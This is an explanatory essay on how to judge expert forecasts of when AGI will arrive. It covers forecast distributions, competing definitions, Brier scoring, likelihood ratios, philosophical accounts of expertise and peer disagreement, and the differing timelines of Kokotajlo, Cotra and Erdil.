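# Weighing expert opinion on AI timelines when the experts say they do not know

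## What expert forecasts of AI are, and why they are hard to use

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. People most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across most mental work. When journalists, investors and officials ask experts what year AGI will arrive, the experts often name one and add that nobody knows.

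In April 2025, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI very quickly becomes superhuman. Nine months later they had revised their estimates, and The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and other outlets reported that a leading expert had pushed back his date for the possible end of humanity. The AI Futures Project, their group, published a correction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that they had been highly uncertain all along and could not "confidently predict a specific year". They had nevertheless given years, and in some cases months, which is compatible with their uncertainty given what a forecast of this kind contains.

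### A spread of years

A careful timeline forecast is a probability distribution that gives, for every year, the chance that the event will have happened by then. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 25% by 2030, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2055 and 90% by 2090, leaving 10% for later or never. The median is 2036, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2090, with a 10% chance on each side. The mode, or most likely single year, is much earlier, around 2029 or 2030, because the forecaster assigns 15 percentage points to those two years and 25 to the next six. If asked for a date, the forecaster could honestly say 2030 or 2036, but would give each year less than a 10% chance of being exactly right.

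A second forecaster might share the median of 2036 but have an 80% interval of 2033 to 2040. The first thinks there is a one in four chance of AGI by 2030, while the second thinks there is almost none. That difference matters to a ministry deciding what to have ready by 2030, but the median doesn't show it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours' March 2025 review of expert forecasts, compares groups by the year in which their estimated chance of AGI reaches 25%. That year is more useful than the median to someone who worries about being unprepared.

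The newspapers mixed up these summary figures. The year in the title *AI 2027* was a mode. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several articles compared the old mode with new medians, or with what the group's computer model produced with every input set to its median (a third kind of "date", which can differ substantially from the median of the model's simulations). Some also mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. According to the AI Futures Project's own record, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated the change and wrongly described the earlier forecasts as confident.

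Readers also need to know when a forecast was made, because a quotation eighteen months old may no longer describe what its author thinks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, then drifted to 2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracked a set of named forecasters, found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several then moved them later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

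### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

Forecasts of AGI are also hard to compare because people define the term differently. *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse) starts from OpenAI's description of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set a much higher bar that included physical skill and every human cognitive capability, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a test with four conditions, one of which requires robotics. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares several definitions, including one from the Forecasting Research Institute that requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical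 work, at no more than five times the human cost. Because definitions vary so much, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "tends to confuse more than it clarifies". She prefers the vaguer "human-level AI" because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder test than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires only "most" rather than "every". A single task that machines couldn't yet do better and more cheaply would delay HLMI but not OpenAI's AGI.

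Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the largest past technological revolutions, or more. A system that sped up science enough might qualify without matching people at everything. AGI might also exist for years before firms and laws adapted and the world changed that much.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 shows how far apart the answers can be. Its participants included superforecasters, people chosen for a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a follow-up survey they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by then, which the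 survey tied to world output in some year exceeding that of the best previous year by more than 15%. 80,000 Hours reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AI meeting Metaculus's four-part test by about 2048. Perhaps some of the gap comes from asking at a different time. But anyone quoting just one of these figures as "the superforecasters' view of AGI" could make them sound fairly open to AGI by mid-century or dismissive of it even by 2070.

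Even one person's dates may refer to different things. Kokotajlo's recorded median fell from 2050 to 2030 within the year 2020. The first figure is a reading of his forecast for HLMI, while the second comes from a remark about the "point of no return", after which human decisions could no longer change the outcome. Some of the twenty-year drop may therefore reflect a change in what he was forecasting. Hassabis gave "5 to 10 years" for his demanding definition in January 2026 and a few months later said "2030 plus or minus a year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and sided with the earlier one. Although Marcus is a persistent critic of the industry's claims, he shares Hassabis's January definition and did not dispute the January date under it.

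### Whose forecasts people cite

Nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of AGI, and Hastings-Woodhouse observes that it is unclear what would qualify someone to do so. Experience building AI systems might help, and so might a good record of forecasting other questions. 80,000 Hours concludes that every group of experts has its own weaknesses, and it compares five such groups. Its figures are now outdated, but they show that the groups differ in much more than the dates they forecast.

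| Group | When they answered | 25% chance by | What they were forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | AGI, with no clear definition |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Metaculus's four-part test |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | about 2029 | The same test |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | HLMI |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | The same test as Metaculus |

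Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, but they have also bet their careers on AI and have money to raise. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis said he also meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. That may be a good reason to speak urgently, but it makes his date harder to read as a plain estimate.

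Researchers at large have less of a stake and know the technology, but they mostly lack practice at forecasting. A person can publish for years on one class of algorithm without having to think about the pace of the whole field. The surveys show signs of this inexperience, since respondents gave much later dates for automating all occupations than for machines that can do all tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

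Superforecasters have the opposite strengths. They have shown they can put sensible numbers on uncertain events over months or a few years. But the XPT group knew little about AI and answered before the release of ChatGPT, and its forecast for the growth of computing power had already proved wrong by the time of the review. Samotsvety had followed AI much more closely and expected AGI much sooner. Their knowledge may explain the difference, or people who already think AI is important may be more likely to study it. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right.

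Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine hundreds of individual predictions, which anyone can submit. Their combined forecasts have done well on near-term politics and economics. When a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When do experts think human level AI will be created*, cited Metaculus in support of a claim about experts, a commenter objected that readers would think it pooled expert predictions. The objection is fair, though a good forecasting record might matter more than a job title.

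Independent analysts, whom the review does not treat as a group, publish their reasoning in enough detail for others to criticise it. But there are few of them, and their conclusions depend heavily on which data they trust. In the autumn of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates much earlier, mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. But around the same time, Naam looked at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work the systems manage far shorter tasks than the well-known projections imply, and that the gap is growing.

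Todd, who wrote the review, has since checked whose forecasts did best. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that over eighteen months superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. This should make a cynic trust the leaders' forecasts more. But the tally is informal and covers a short period, and being roughly right about next year's systems does not settle when AGI will come.

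Expert opinion in late 2026 varies widely. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues as giving a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Hassabis now says AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the expert panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Different definitions cannot explain all of this variation, since the definition Hassabis gave in January is more demanding than the panel's, yet his date is two decades earlier.

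### Calibration and the Brier score

One would like to settle such disputes by checking who has been right. A single probability is hard to check: company leaders who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2026 are not refuted if the year ends without it, because they thought that the likelier result. Over many forecasts a check becomes possible. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives each forecast a penalty and averages the penalties:

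$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero is perfect.

Suppose four people forecast the same five events, and four of the five happen. Ana says 80% every time, so her score is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16, where lower is better. Ben says 100% every time. His error is 0 on the four events that happen and 1 on the fifth, so he scores 0.20. Chloe says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Dev says 90% for the four events that happen and 20% for the one that does not, so he scores (4 × 0.1² + 0.2²) / 5 = 0.016. Ana is perfectly calibrated here, but Dev beats her because he could tell which event was doubtful. Forecasters score better both by being honest about their uncertainty and by knowing more, though five questions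 are far too few to tell knowledge from luck.

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting it. A forecaster who gives it a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 will take a penalty of about 0.12 if it does not come and 0.42 if it does, and neither penalty would be much evidence of the forecaster's skill. Some forecasts cannot be scored at all. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, it does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could judge the prediction a year later. It also gives no probability to score. This is odd because the report grades its own predictions every autumn (two right, five partly right and three wrong for the previous year) and judges a prediction with several conditions by all of them.

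People score forecasters on nearer questions, such as test results or company revenue, and hope that skill there carries over to a stranger and more distant event. Anyone who wants to use these forecasts has to judge whether it does and, more broadly, when an expert's word is evidence about the future, what weakens that evidence, and what to do with what remains.

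## When an expert's word counts as evidence

A statement is evidence for a claim if people would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. For an expert who says that AGI will arrive before 2035, it is

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{expert says "before 2035"} \mid \text{AGI arrives before 2035})}{P(\text{expert says "before 2035"} \mid \text{AGI arrives later or never})}$$

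Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2035. She thinks a certain expert would say "before 2035" 80% of the time if AGI does arrive before then and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Imagine 1,000 futures she considers equally likely. AGI arrives before 2035 in 300 of them, and the expert predicts it in 240 of those. In the other 700 it does not, but he still predicts it in 280. He therefore says "before 2035" in 520 futures and is right in 240 of them, or about 46%, so hearing him should raise her estimate from 30% to 46%. In odds, she starts at 3 to 7 and multiplies by 2, the ratio of 80% to 40%, to get 6 to 7.

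Another expert would say "before 2035" 80% of the time whether or not it is true. He says it in 240 of the 300 futures where it is true and 560 of the 700 where it is false. It is therefore true in 240 of the 800 futures where he says it, or 30%, which is the probability she started with. She learns nothing about the date from his statement, even if he is sincere, famous and very well informed about AI.

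An expert's forecast of when AGI will arrive can track the actual date only through present facts that bear on it, such as how quickly AI systems are improving and how much companies can spend on them. This is because AGI's future arrival cannot cause a forecast made today, the way a crash causes an eyewitness to report it. Experts are worth listening to if they know the relevant facts better than the listener does, or understand better what those facts imply.

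Experts also tend to give probabilities, or at least to hedge. Botting (2018) points out that a hedged opinion may still give the listener a strong reason to adopt the same hedged attitude. If the expert is well calibrated and knows everything the listener knows, the listener can adopt his probability as her own. Usually she can't tell how well calibrated he is, and nobody publishes figures like the 80% and 40% in the example above. She has to estimate them from what she can find out about him, and philosophers have drawn up lists of what to look for.

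### Walton's six questions

Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats the appeal to an expert as a standard form of argument. A person is an expert in some subject, the person asserts a claim that belongs to that subject, and so the claim is plausibly true. The conclusion holds only provisionally, and a listener tests it with six critical questions:

1. Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert?
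2. Field: is the person an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
3. Opinion: what did the person actually assert that implies the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the person personally reliable as a source?
5. Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts assert?
6. Backup evidence: does the person's assertion rest on evidence?

Walton concludes that it is better to question an expert in this way than to accept or reject the opinion on trust alone. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* notes that all such schemes, however many questions they include, assume that an expert's judgement counts as evidence. That assumption fails when the expert's likelihood ratio is 1, because the judgement then provides no evidence.

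One argument is that AGI will probably arrive by 2029 because Demis Hassabis says so. He does well on expertise, having run one of the leading AI laboratories for years. To establish his opinion, a listener would need to know whether he still means AGI by his demanding January definition or something easier. His statement that he chose urgent language partly to get governments' attention bears on his trustworthiness. The claim does badly on consistency, since the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median of 2050. As for backup evidence, a date given in an interview usually comes with only a sentence or two of reasons.

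The field question is the hardest. According to *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010), a listener checking the premises needs to know who is an expert in which area, what that expert asserts, and which area the assertion belongs to. Hassabis is an expert in artificial intelligence and in running a company that builds it, but it is not obvious that the arrival date of AGI belongs to either subject.

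### A question without a field

Holden Karnofsky wrote *AI Timelines* around 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had spent several years studying when transformative AI might come. He argued that his claims were about topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". Without such a field, no job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI might come.

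Karnofsky's colleagues at Open Philanthropy had split the question of AI timelines into parts that did have experts. Estimating how much computation it would take to train a model as large as a human brain requires knowledge of AI and neuroscience. Growth economists can judge whether the economy could grow explosively this century, and historians can check whether AI has a history of hype. Open Philanthropy had specialists review most of the resulting reports. But a neuroscientist who approves an estimate of the brain's computing power has not approved the economics, or the reasoning that combines the parts into a date. Karnofsky was not sure that the whole question was suited to an academic field. He compared it to predicting election winners, which is a different activity from political science.

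The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions of a subject and the skill to answer new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what other researchers make of it. Nobody can show that they are a strong expert on when AGI will arrive. Some people, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, are experts in the weaker sense because they know the data, the competing models and the usual objections. That knowledge is worth something, since it makes them less likely to overlook an important consideration. But they could still be wrong about the main questions, just as a scholar could know every argument astrologers have ever had about birth charts and be unable to predict anything from one.

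Karnofsky's description is a little less true now than when he wrote it. METR, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute all work on parts of the question and publicly criticise one another's methods. They still lack a shared body of demonstrable results, which is usually how outsiders recognise a field's experts.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman mainly discusses a novice faced with two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinion of her own on the matter, or none she trusts enough to choose between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might still use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other people's appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

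The experts' arguments are hard for a lay reader to use directly, because they are largely what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only insiders can check. She can still learn from how the exchange goes. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other brings, and the other never answers in return, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick and fluent replies are a much weaker sign, because people can learn to debate well without learning the subject. She can apply this test to AI timelines, because Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their model and explain their revisions, and Naam has publicly explained why he thinks the well-known projections don't hold for real work. Even if she can't settle that dispute, she can see who responds to whom. She can't do this with a company leader who names a year without giving reasons.

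Counting the experts on each side seems simpler, but Goldman shows that an extra expert sometimes adds nothing. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' each believing a claim $H$. The likelihood ratio for both of them together is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction compares how often the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. If he agrees equally often in both cases, the fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no further evidence. This is true even if he often disagrees with the first expert, for example if he agrees only 40% of the time in each case.

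In the earlier example, one expert moved the listener from 30% to 46%. A second expert with the same 80% and 40% would move her to 63% if he reached his view independently, but would leave her at 46% if he merely echoed the first. His agreement also counts if he listens to the first expert's reasons, looks for objections the first missed, and finds that those objections fail, because he might have caught a mistake. Goldman therefore allows a novice to go with a near-unanimous body of experts whom she has reason to think at least partly independent, but experts on AI timelines are not close to unanimous. Goldman does not think she should trust a bare majority, since the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent.

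Appraisals by others include formal credentials. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic, so Goldman treats the credential as a kind of agreement among experts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how to build or analyse models, but examiners do not test whether the candidate can predict when AGI will arrive. The title of superforecaster does reflect forecasting skill, though on other subjects and over shorter periods. Goldman also describes the rule that governed scientific testimony in American courts from 1923 to 1993, which required an expert's method to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. It is hard to think of a method for forecasting AGI's arrival that would have met that standard.

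### Who gains from an early date

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies might have chosen to study more promising drugs, but a reader would still be right to take the sponsor into account.

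The heads of AI companies have investors to persuade, and many would probably say "soon" whether or not it was true. Suppose one of them has a 95% chance of predicting AGI before 2035 if it will arrive by then, and an 85% chance if it won't. Hearing that prediction should raise our listener's estimate that AGI will arrive by then from 30% to only about 32%. But if he said that AGI would not arrive before 2035, her estimate should fall to 12.5%, because he is three times as likely to say that if it is true as if it is false. A financial interest makes a person's convenient statements nearly useless as evidence, but it can make an inconvenient statement stronger evidence than the same words from a neutral party.

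Professional interests are harder to spot. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its results to attract funding, and that outsiders will struggle to notice because the people best placed to correct the exaggeration share the bias. Academic AI researchers benefit when the public thinks their subject is about to transform the world. Organisations that study the dangers of AI raise money more easily if donors think AGI is near. Professional sceptics' reputations would suffer if AGI were near. Karnofsky objects to relying only on AI researchers, which he compares to relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He says AI researchers have part of the picture, but that building advanced systems is a different activity from forecasting. He also discloses that his own organisation produced many of the reports he relies on.

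Goldman says a novice with no other evidence should prefer an unbiased expert to one with a clear bias. This helps little when every expert has something at stake. The people with the most at stake may also have the best information, which could be why company leaders did better than the other groups in Todd's informal tally of recent forecasts.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice can't tell what it is. There is no such series of tests for predictions of when AGI will arrive.

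### Whether building AI teaches people to forecast it

Many people trust AI researchers' hunches about AGI simply because the researchers have worked on AI for decades. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein investigated when such experience produces reliable intuition. Kahneman was known for his research on errors of judgement, while Klein had studied how firefighters and others make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

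Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in their 2009 paper "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" that intuition becomes trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular cases, they identified real cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People who predict the prices of individual shares don't meet the conditions, because if useful public cues existed, the price would already reflect them.

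Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same category as predicting share prices. They cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. They infer from this that the task itself is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They suggest that the 20th century would have been very different, in ways no one can specify, if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

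People who build AI systems get enough feedback to develop good judgement about some questions. A researcher who changes the way a model learns can often see within days whether the change helped, and she may do this hundreds of times in a few years, so her hunches about the next experiment deserve some trust. Predicting what the best models will be able to do next year is harder because the feedback takes months and she gets only a few rounds of it, although she can also learn from measured trends. The only feedback anyone has had on when AGI will arrive is that it hasn't arrived yet.

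Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will do well commercially without being good at judging whether its shares are cheap. Such experts easily become overconfident, because they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones. Neither they nor their listeners can easily see where the skill stops. An expert's confidence is no guide, since people can feel confident because the information fits together well, even when it is sparse and poor.

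*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason for doubt. It points out that the people who build today's AI have no mathematical theory of why it works so well and arrive at much of the design by trial and error. Their forecasts may therefore rest on watching rapid progress, much as a layperson's would. But the nurses had no theory either. Their intuition was good because they got feedback, and AI researchers would lack feedback about AGI even with a perfect theory of their current models. One reply to the post objects that if a missing theory were a strong reason for distrust, people should have trusted the researchers of fifty years ago, who worked on an older, rule-based kind of AI, and that would have been a mistake. Other replies add that doubts about the experts are a reason to be uncertain in both directions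 and do not show that AGI is far off.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, while serious forecasters of AI use explicit models. Explicit methods do often work better where cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein describe, simple formulas did better than professionals' judgements in 63, worse in 8, and no differently in 65. But they also say that a formula needs, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. AGI has no agreed definition and no earlier cases, and many forecasters expect AI to change the conditions by speeding up its own development.

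AI progress might be more regular than politics. If it depends mostly on steady growth in computing power, it is more like an engineering trend. If it depends on new ideas, or on wars and regulation, then Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about political forecasts seems about right for AI too. I think most informed people would put it somewhere between the two, but timeline forecasters disagree about how close it is to either end.

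### When an argument replaces the expert

An explicit model has another advantage over a hunch, which is that other people can inspect it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, argued in December 2007 that *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He meant that once a listener fully knows the argument for a claim, it hardly matters who is making it. In symbols,

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument}, \text{expert accepts it}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

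Suppose a radiologist tells a patient that her arm is broken. A break affects the X-ray image, and the image affects what the radiologist believes, so his opinion is evidence of a break only because it is evidence of what the image shows. If the patient can see in the image that the bone is in two pieces, his opinion adds almost nothing. But if the break is a hairline crack and she sees only grey, she still depends on him almost completely, even though they are looking at the same image.

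Arguments about AI timelines usually have some parts that anyone can check and others that a layperson will find hard to judge. Suppose an analyst says that AI can now complete tasks that take a person one working day, that this length doubles every six months, and that AGI will need to handle tasks that take a working year. A working year is about 250 days, or roughly eight doublings, so the analyst concludes that AGI is four years away. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a professor's approval would not make it more correct. But a layperson will find it hard to judge whether the test tasks resemble real work, whether the doubling will continue, or whether year-long tasks are the right standard for AGI. On those points she still learns something from who accepts the argument, especially if they understand the subject and would have liked to find a flaw.

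Yudkowsky accepts that an expert's authority always carries some weight. A good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a step in the argument may take intuition that comes only with decades of experience. For AI timelines, Kahneman and Klein's conditions weaken the second reason, because decades of building AI provide little practice at judging when AGI will come. The first reason is stronger. An AI researcher may well know what a layperson reading a persuasive essay would not, such as that a test is easy to cheat on or that a trend has already broken.

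### Choosing whom to defer to

Someone who finds all this too difficult might defer to an expert without judging the expert's reasons. She still has to choose which expert, and among the groups that 80,000 Hours compared, that choice could change her forecast by two decades.

A reader who relies on the company leaders assumes that their knowledge of unreleased systems outweighs their financial interest. If she relies on the superforecasters instead, she assumes that their skill at predicting events a few months away carries over to events decades away and makes up for knowing little about AI. Averaging the groups' forecasts also requires judging their reliability, because she has to decide which groups to include, and giving them equal weight means treating them as equally reliable.

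To make any of these choices well, she needs to learn something about AI and forecasting, which is the work she hoped to avoid. She will also need that knowledge later. If a surprisingly capable system comes out next month, someone who copied an expert's date without learning the reasons for it won't know whether to move the date earlier, and will have to wait until the expert speaks again.

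## How disagreement and shared sources weaken expert opinion

A reader who copies one expert's date is relying on that expert to be right, but when experts disagree, most of them must be wrong. Suppose 100 experts each name a period for the arrival of AGI: 20 say before 2030, 40 say the 2030s, 25 say the 2040s, and 15 say later or never. At most 40 of them can be right, so an expert picked at random has at most a 40% chance of being right. If AGI does arrive before 2030, that chance will have been only 20%. The reader can work this out without knowing anything about AI. One of the 100 might still be an excellent forecaster, but the reader would need some way to identify that expert.

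Most forecasters give probabilities, which don't contradict each other so plainly, but a similar limit applies. In 2023, Kokotajlo compared his timelines with those of the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil in a written dialogue called *AI Timelines* (unrelated to Karnofsky's essay of the same name). Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and Erdil gave 6%. Imagine many cases in which two forecasters still give 50% and 6% after hearing each other's arguments. If the event happens in half of those cases, the second forecaster is 44 points too low. If it happens in 28% of them, both are off by 22 points. However often it happens, at least one of them must be off by 22 points or more.

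### Four, thirteen and forty years

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. At the time, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Erdil at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They answered the same question and had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, so neither loose definitions nor lack of thought explains much of the gap.

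Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same kind of model, estimating how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and when companies would have that much. They counted better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's, partly because he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain. Cotra had come to accept much of his reasoning, but she expected more trouble from AI's poor ability to learn on the job and its erratic behaviour in strange situations. She gave a 25% chance that AI would pass the test in the next three or four years, when companies could scale up simply by spending more money, while he thought it more likely than not.

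Erdil gave only a 50% chance that this kind of model captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of it, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. But if it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. He gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. Much of the 27-year gap between his median and Cotra's therefore came from how far he trusted this kind of model.

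They also disagreed about how much to allow for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought the right allowance was about three years, while the others wanted one that grew with the length of the forecast. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of a graph of steady progress in computer chips to allow for delays. This is a good point about trends, but he conceded that the scenarios with early dates looked more like imagined steps. He said he had already allowed for this by doubling the wait, since he could easily picture AGI in 2025 but forecast 2027.

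Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI within a few years to become as adaptable as humans, who evolved to hunt on the savannah but can learn to run companies. Erdil saw this as a main reason to think AI would not soon replace people across the economy. But Cotra thought companies could get around the problem by training AI directly to do AI research, which would then speed up everything else.

Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026. Each participant said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after each stage of the scenario.

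| If this had happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Late 2024: an AI agent is a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Late 2025: agents roughly double AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of one company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil would have continued to disagree widely until AI was already doing the research. Erdil added that he might barely change his view even then if the AI did only the research and not the rest of the work of running the company. The evidence that would lead them to agree might arrive only months before AGI, too late to be much use to anyone preparing for it.

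### Whether equals should meet in the middle

The dialogue did not noticeably change Kokotajlo's forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's record, his median stayed at 2027 for more than a year afterwards. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also still disagreed widely after months of argument. Some philosophers would call this stubbornness unreasonable, at least between equals.

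Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right about such sums, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. Adam Elga (2007) defended a general version called the equal-weight view. On his view, each friend should estimate before the sum how likely she is to be the one who is right if they disagree. For peers, that probability is 50%, and the disagreement alone gives her no reason to change it. If she favoured her own answer every time, she could count the disputes she had "won" and conclude that she was better at arithmetic, without ever checking a sum.

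Thomas Kelly objected that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while her peer misreads it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view both should move to 50%, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. Kelly's total-evidence view (2010) is that each should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a peer read it differently. The first person should still move, but by less. An obvious reply is that she can't tell that she is the one who got it right. Kelly thinks that people who respond correctly to evidence can sometimes recognise that they are doing so. He also accepts that if many peers reach a view independently, their opinions can outweigh one person's own reading of the evidence.

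It is hard to say whether any of the three forecasters were one another's peers. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and could not share everything he knew, so the three didn't have the same evidence. Cotra counted him among a small group whose views in 2020 had turned out better than hers, but she suspected he assumed that anything he could see how to build was only a few years away. Erdil said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

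Elga thought his rule gave little guidance in disputes like this. People who disagree about abortion, his example, usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already thinks the other is unreliable on the subject. If they set aside everything in dispute, they have too little left to judge each other's reliability. Kokotajlo and Erdil likewise disagreed about trends, delays, models and how much an AI must do before it can speed up research, so each could say the other was wrong about all of these and therefore not a peer. This makes the equal-weight view easier to accept, but it also gives the people who most need to reconsider an excuse not to.

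When two friends split a bill and one says her share is $450, more than the whole table spent, the other can reasonably ignore her answer. The forecasters also disagreed about which answers were absurd enough to ignore. Erdil was sceptical of arguments for wild conclusions, such as humanity using a thousand times as much energy within 10 or 20 years. Another forecaster answered that models and debate were a better guide to truth than how wild a conclusion seemed.

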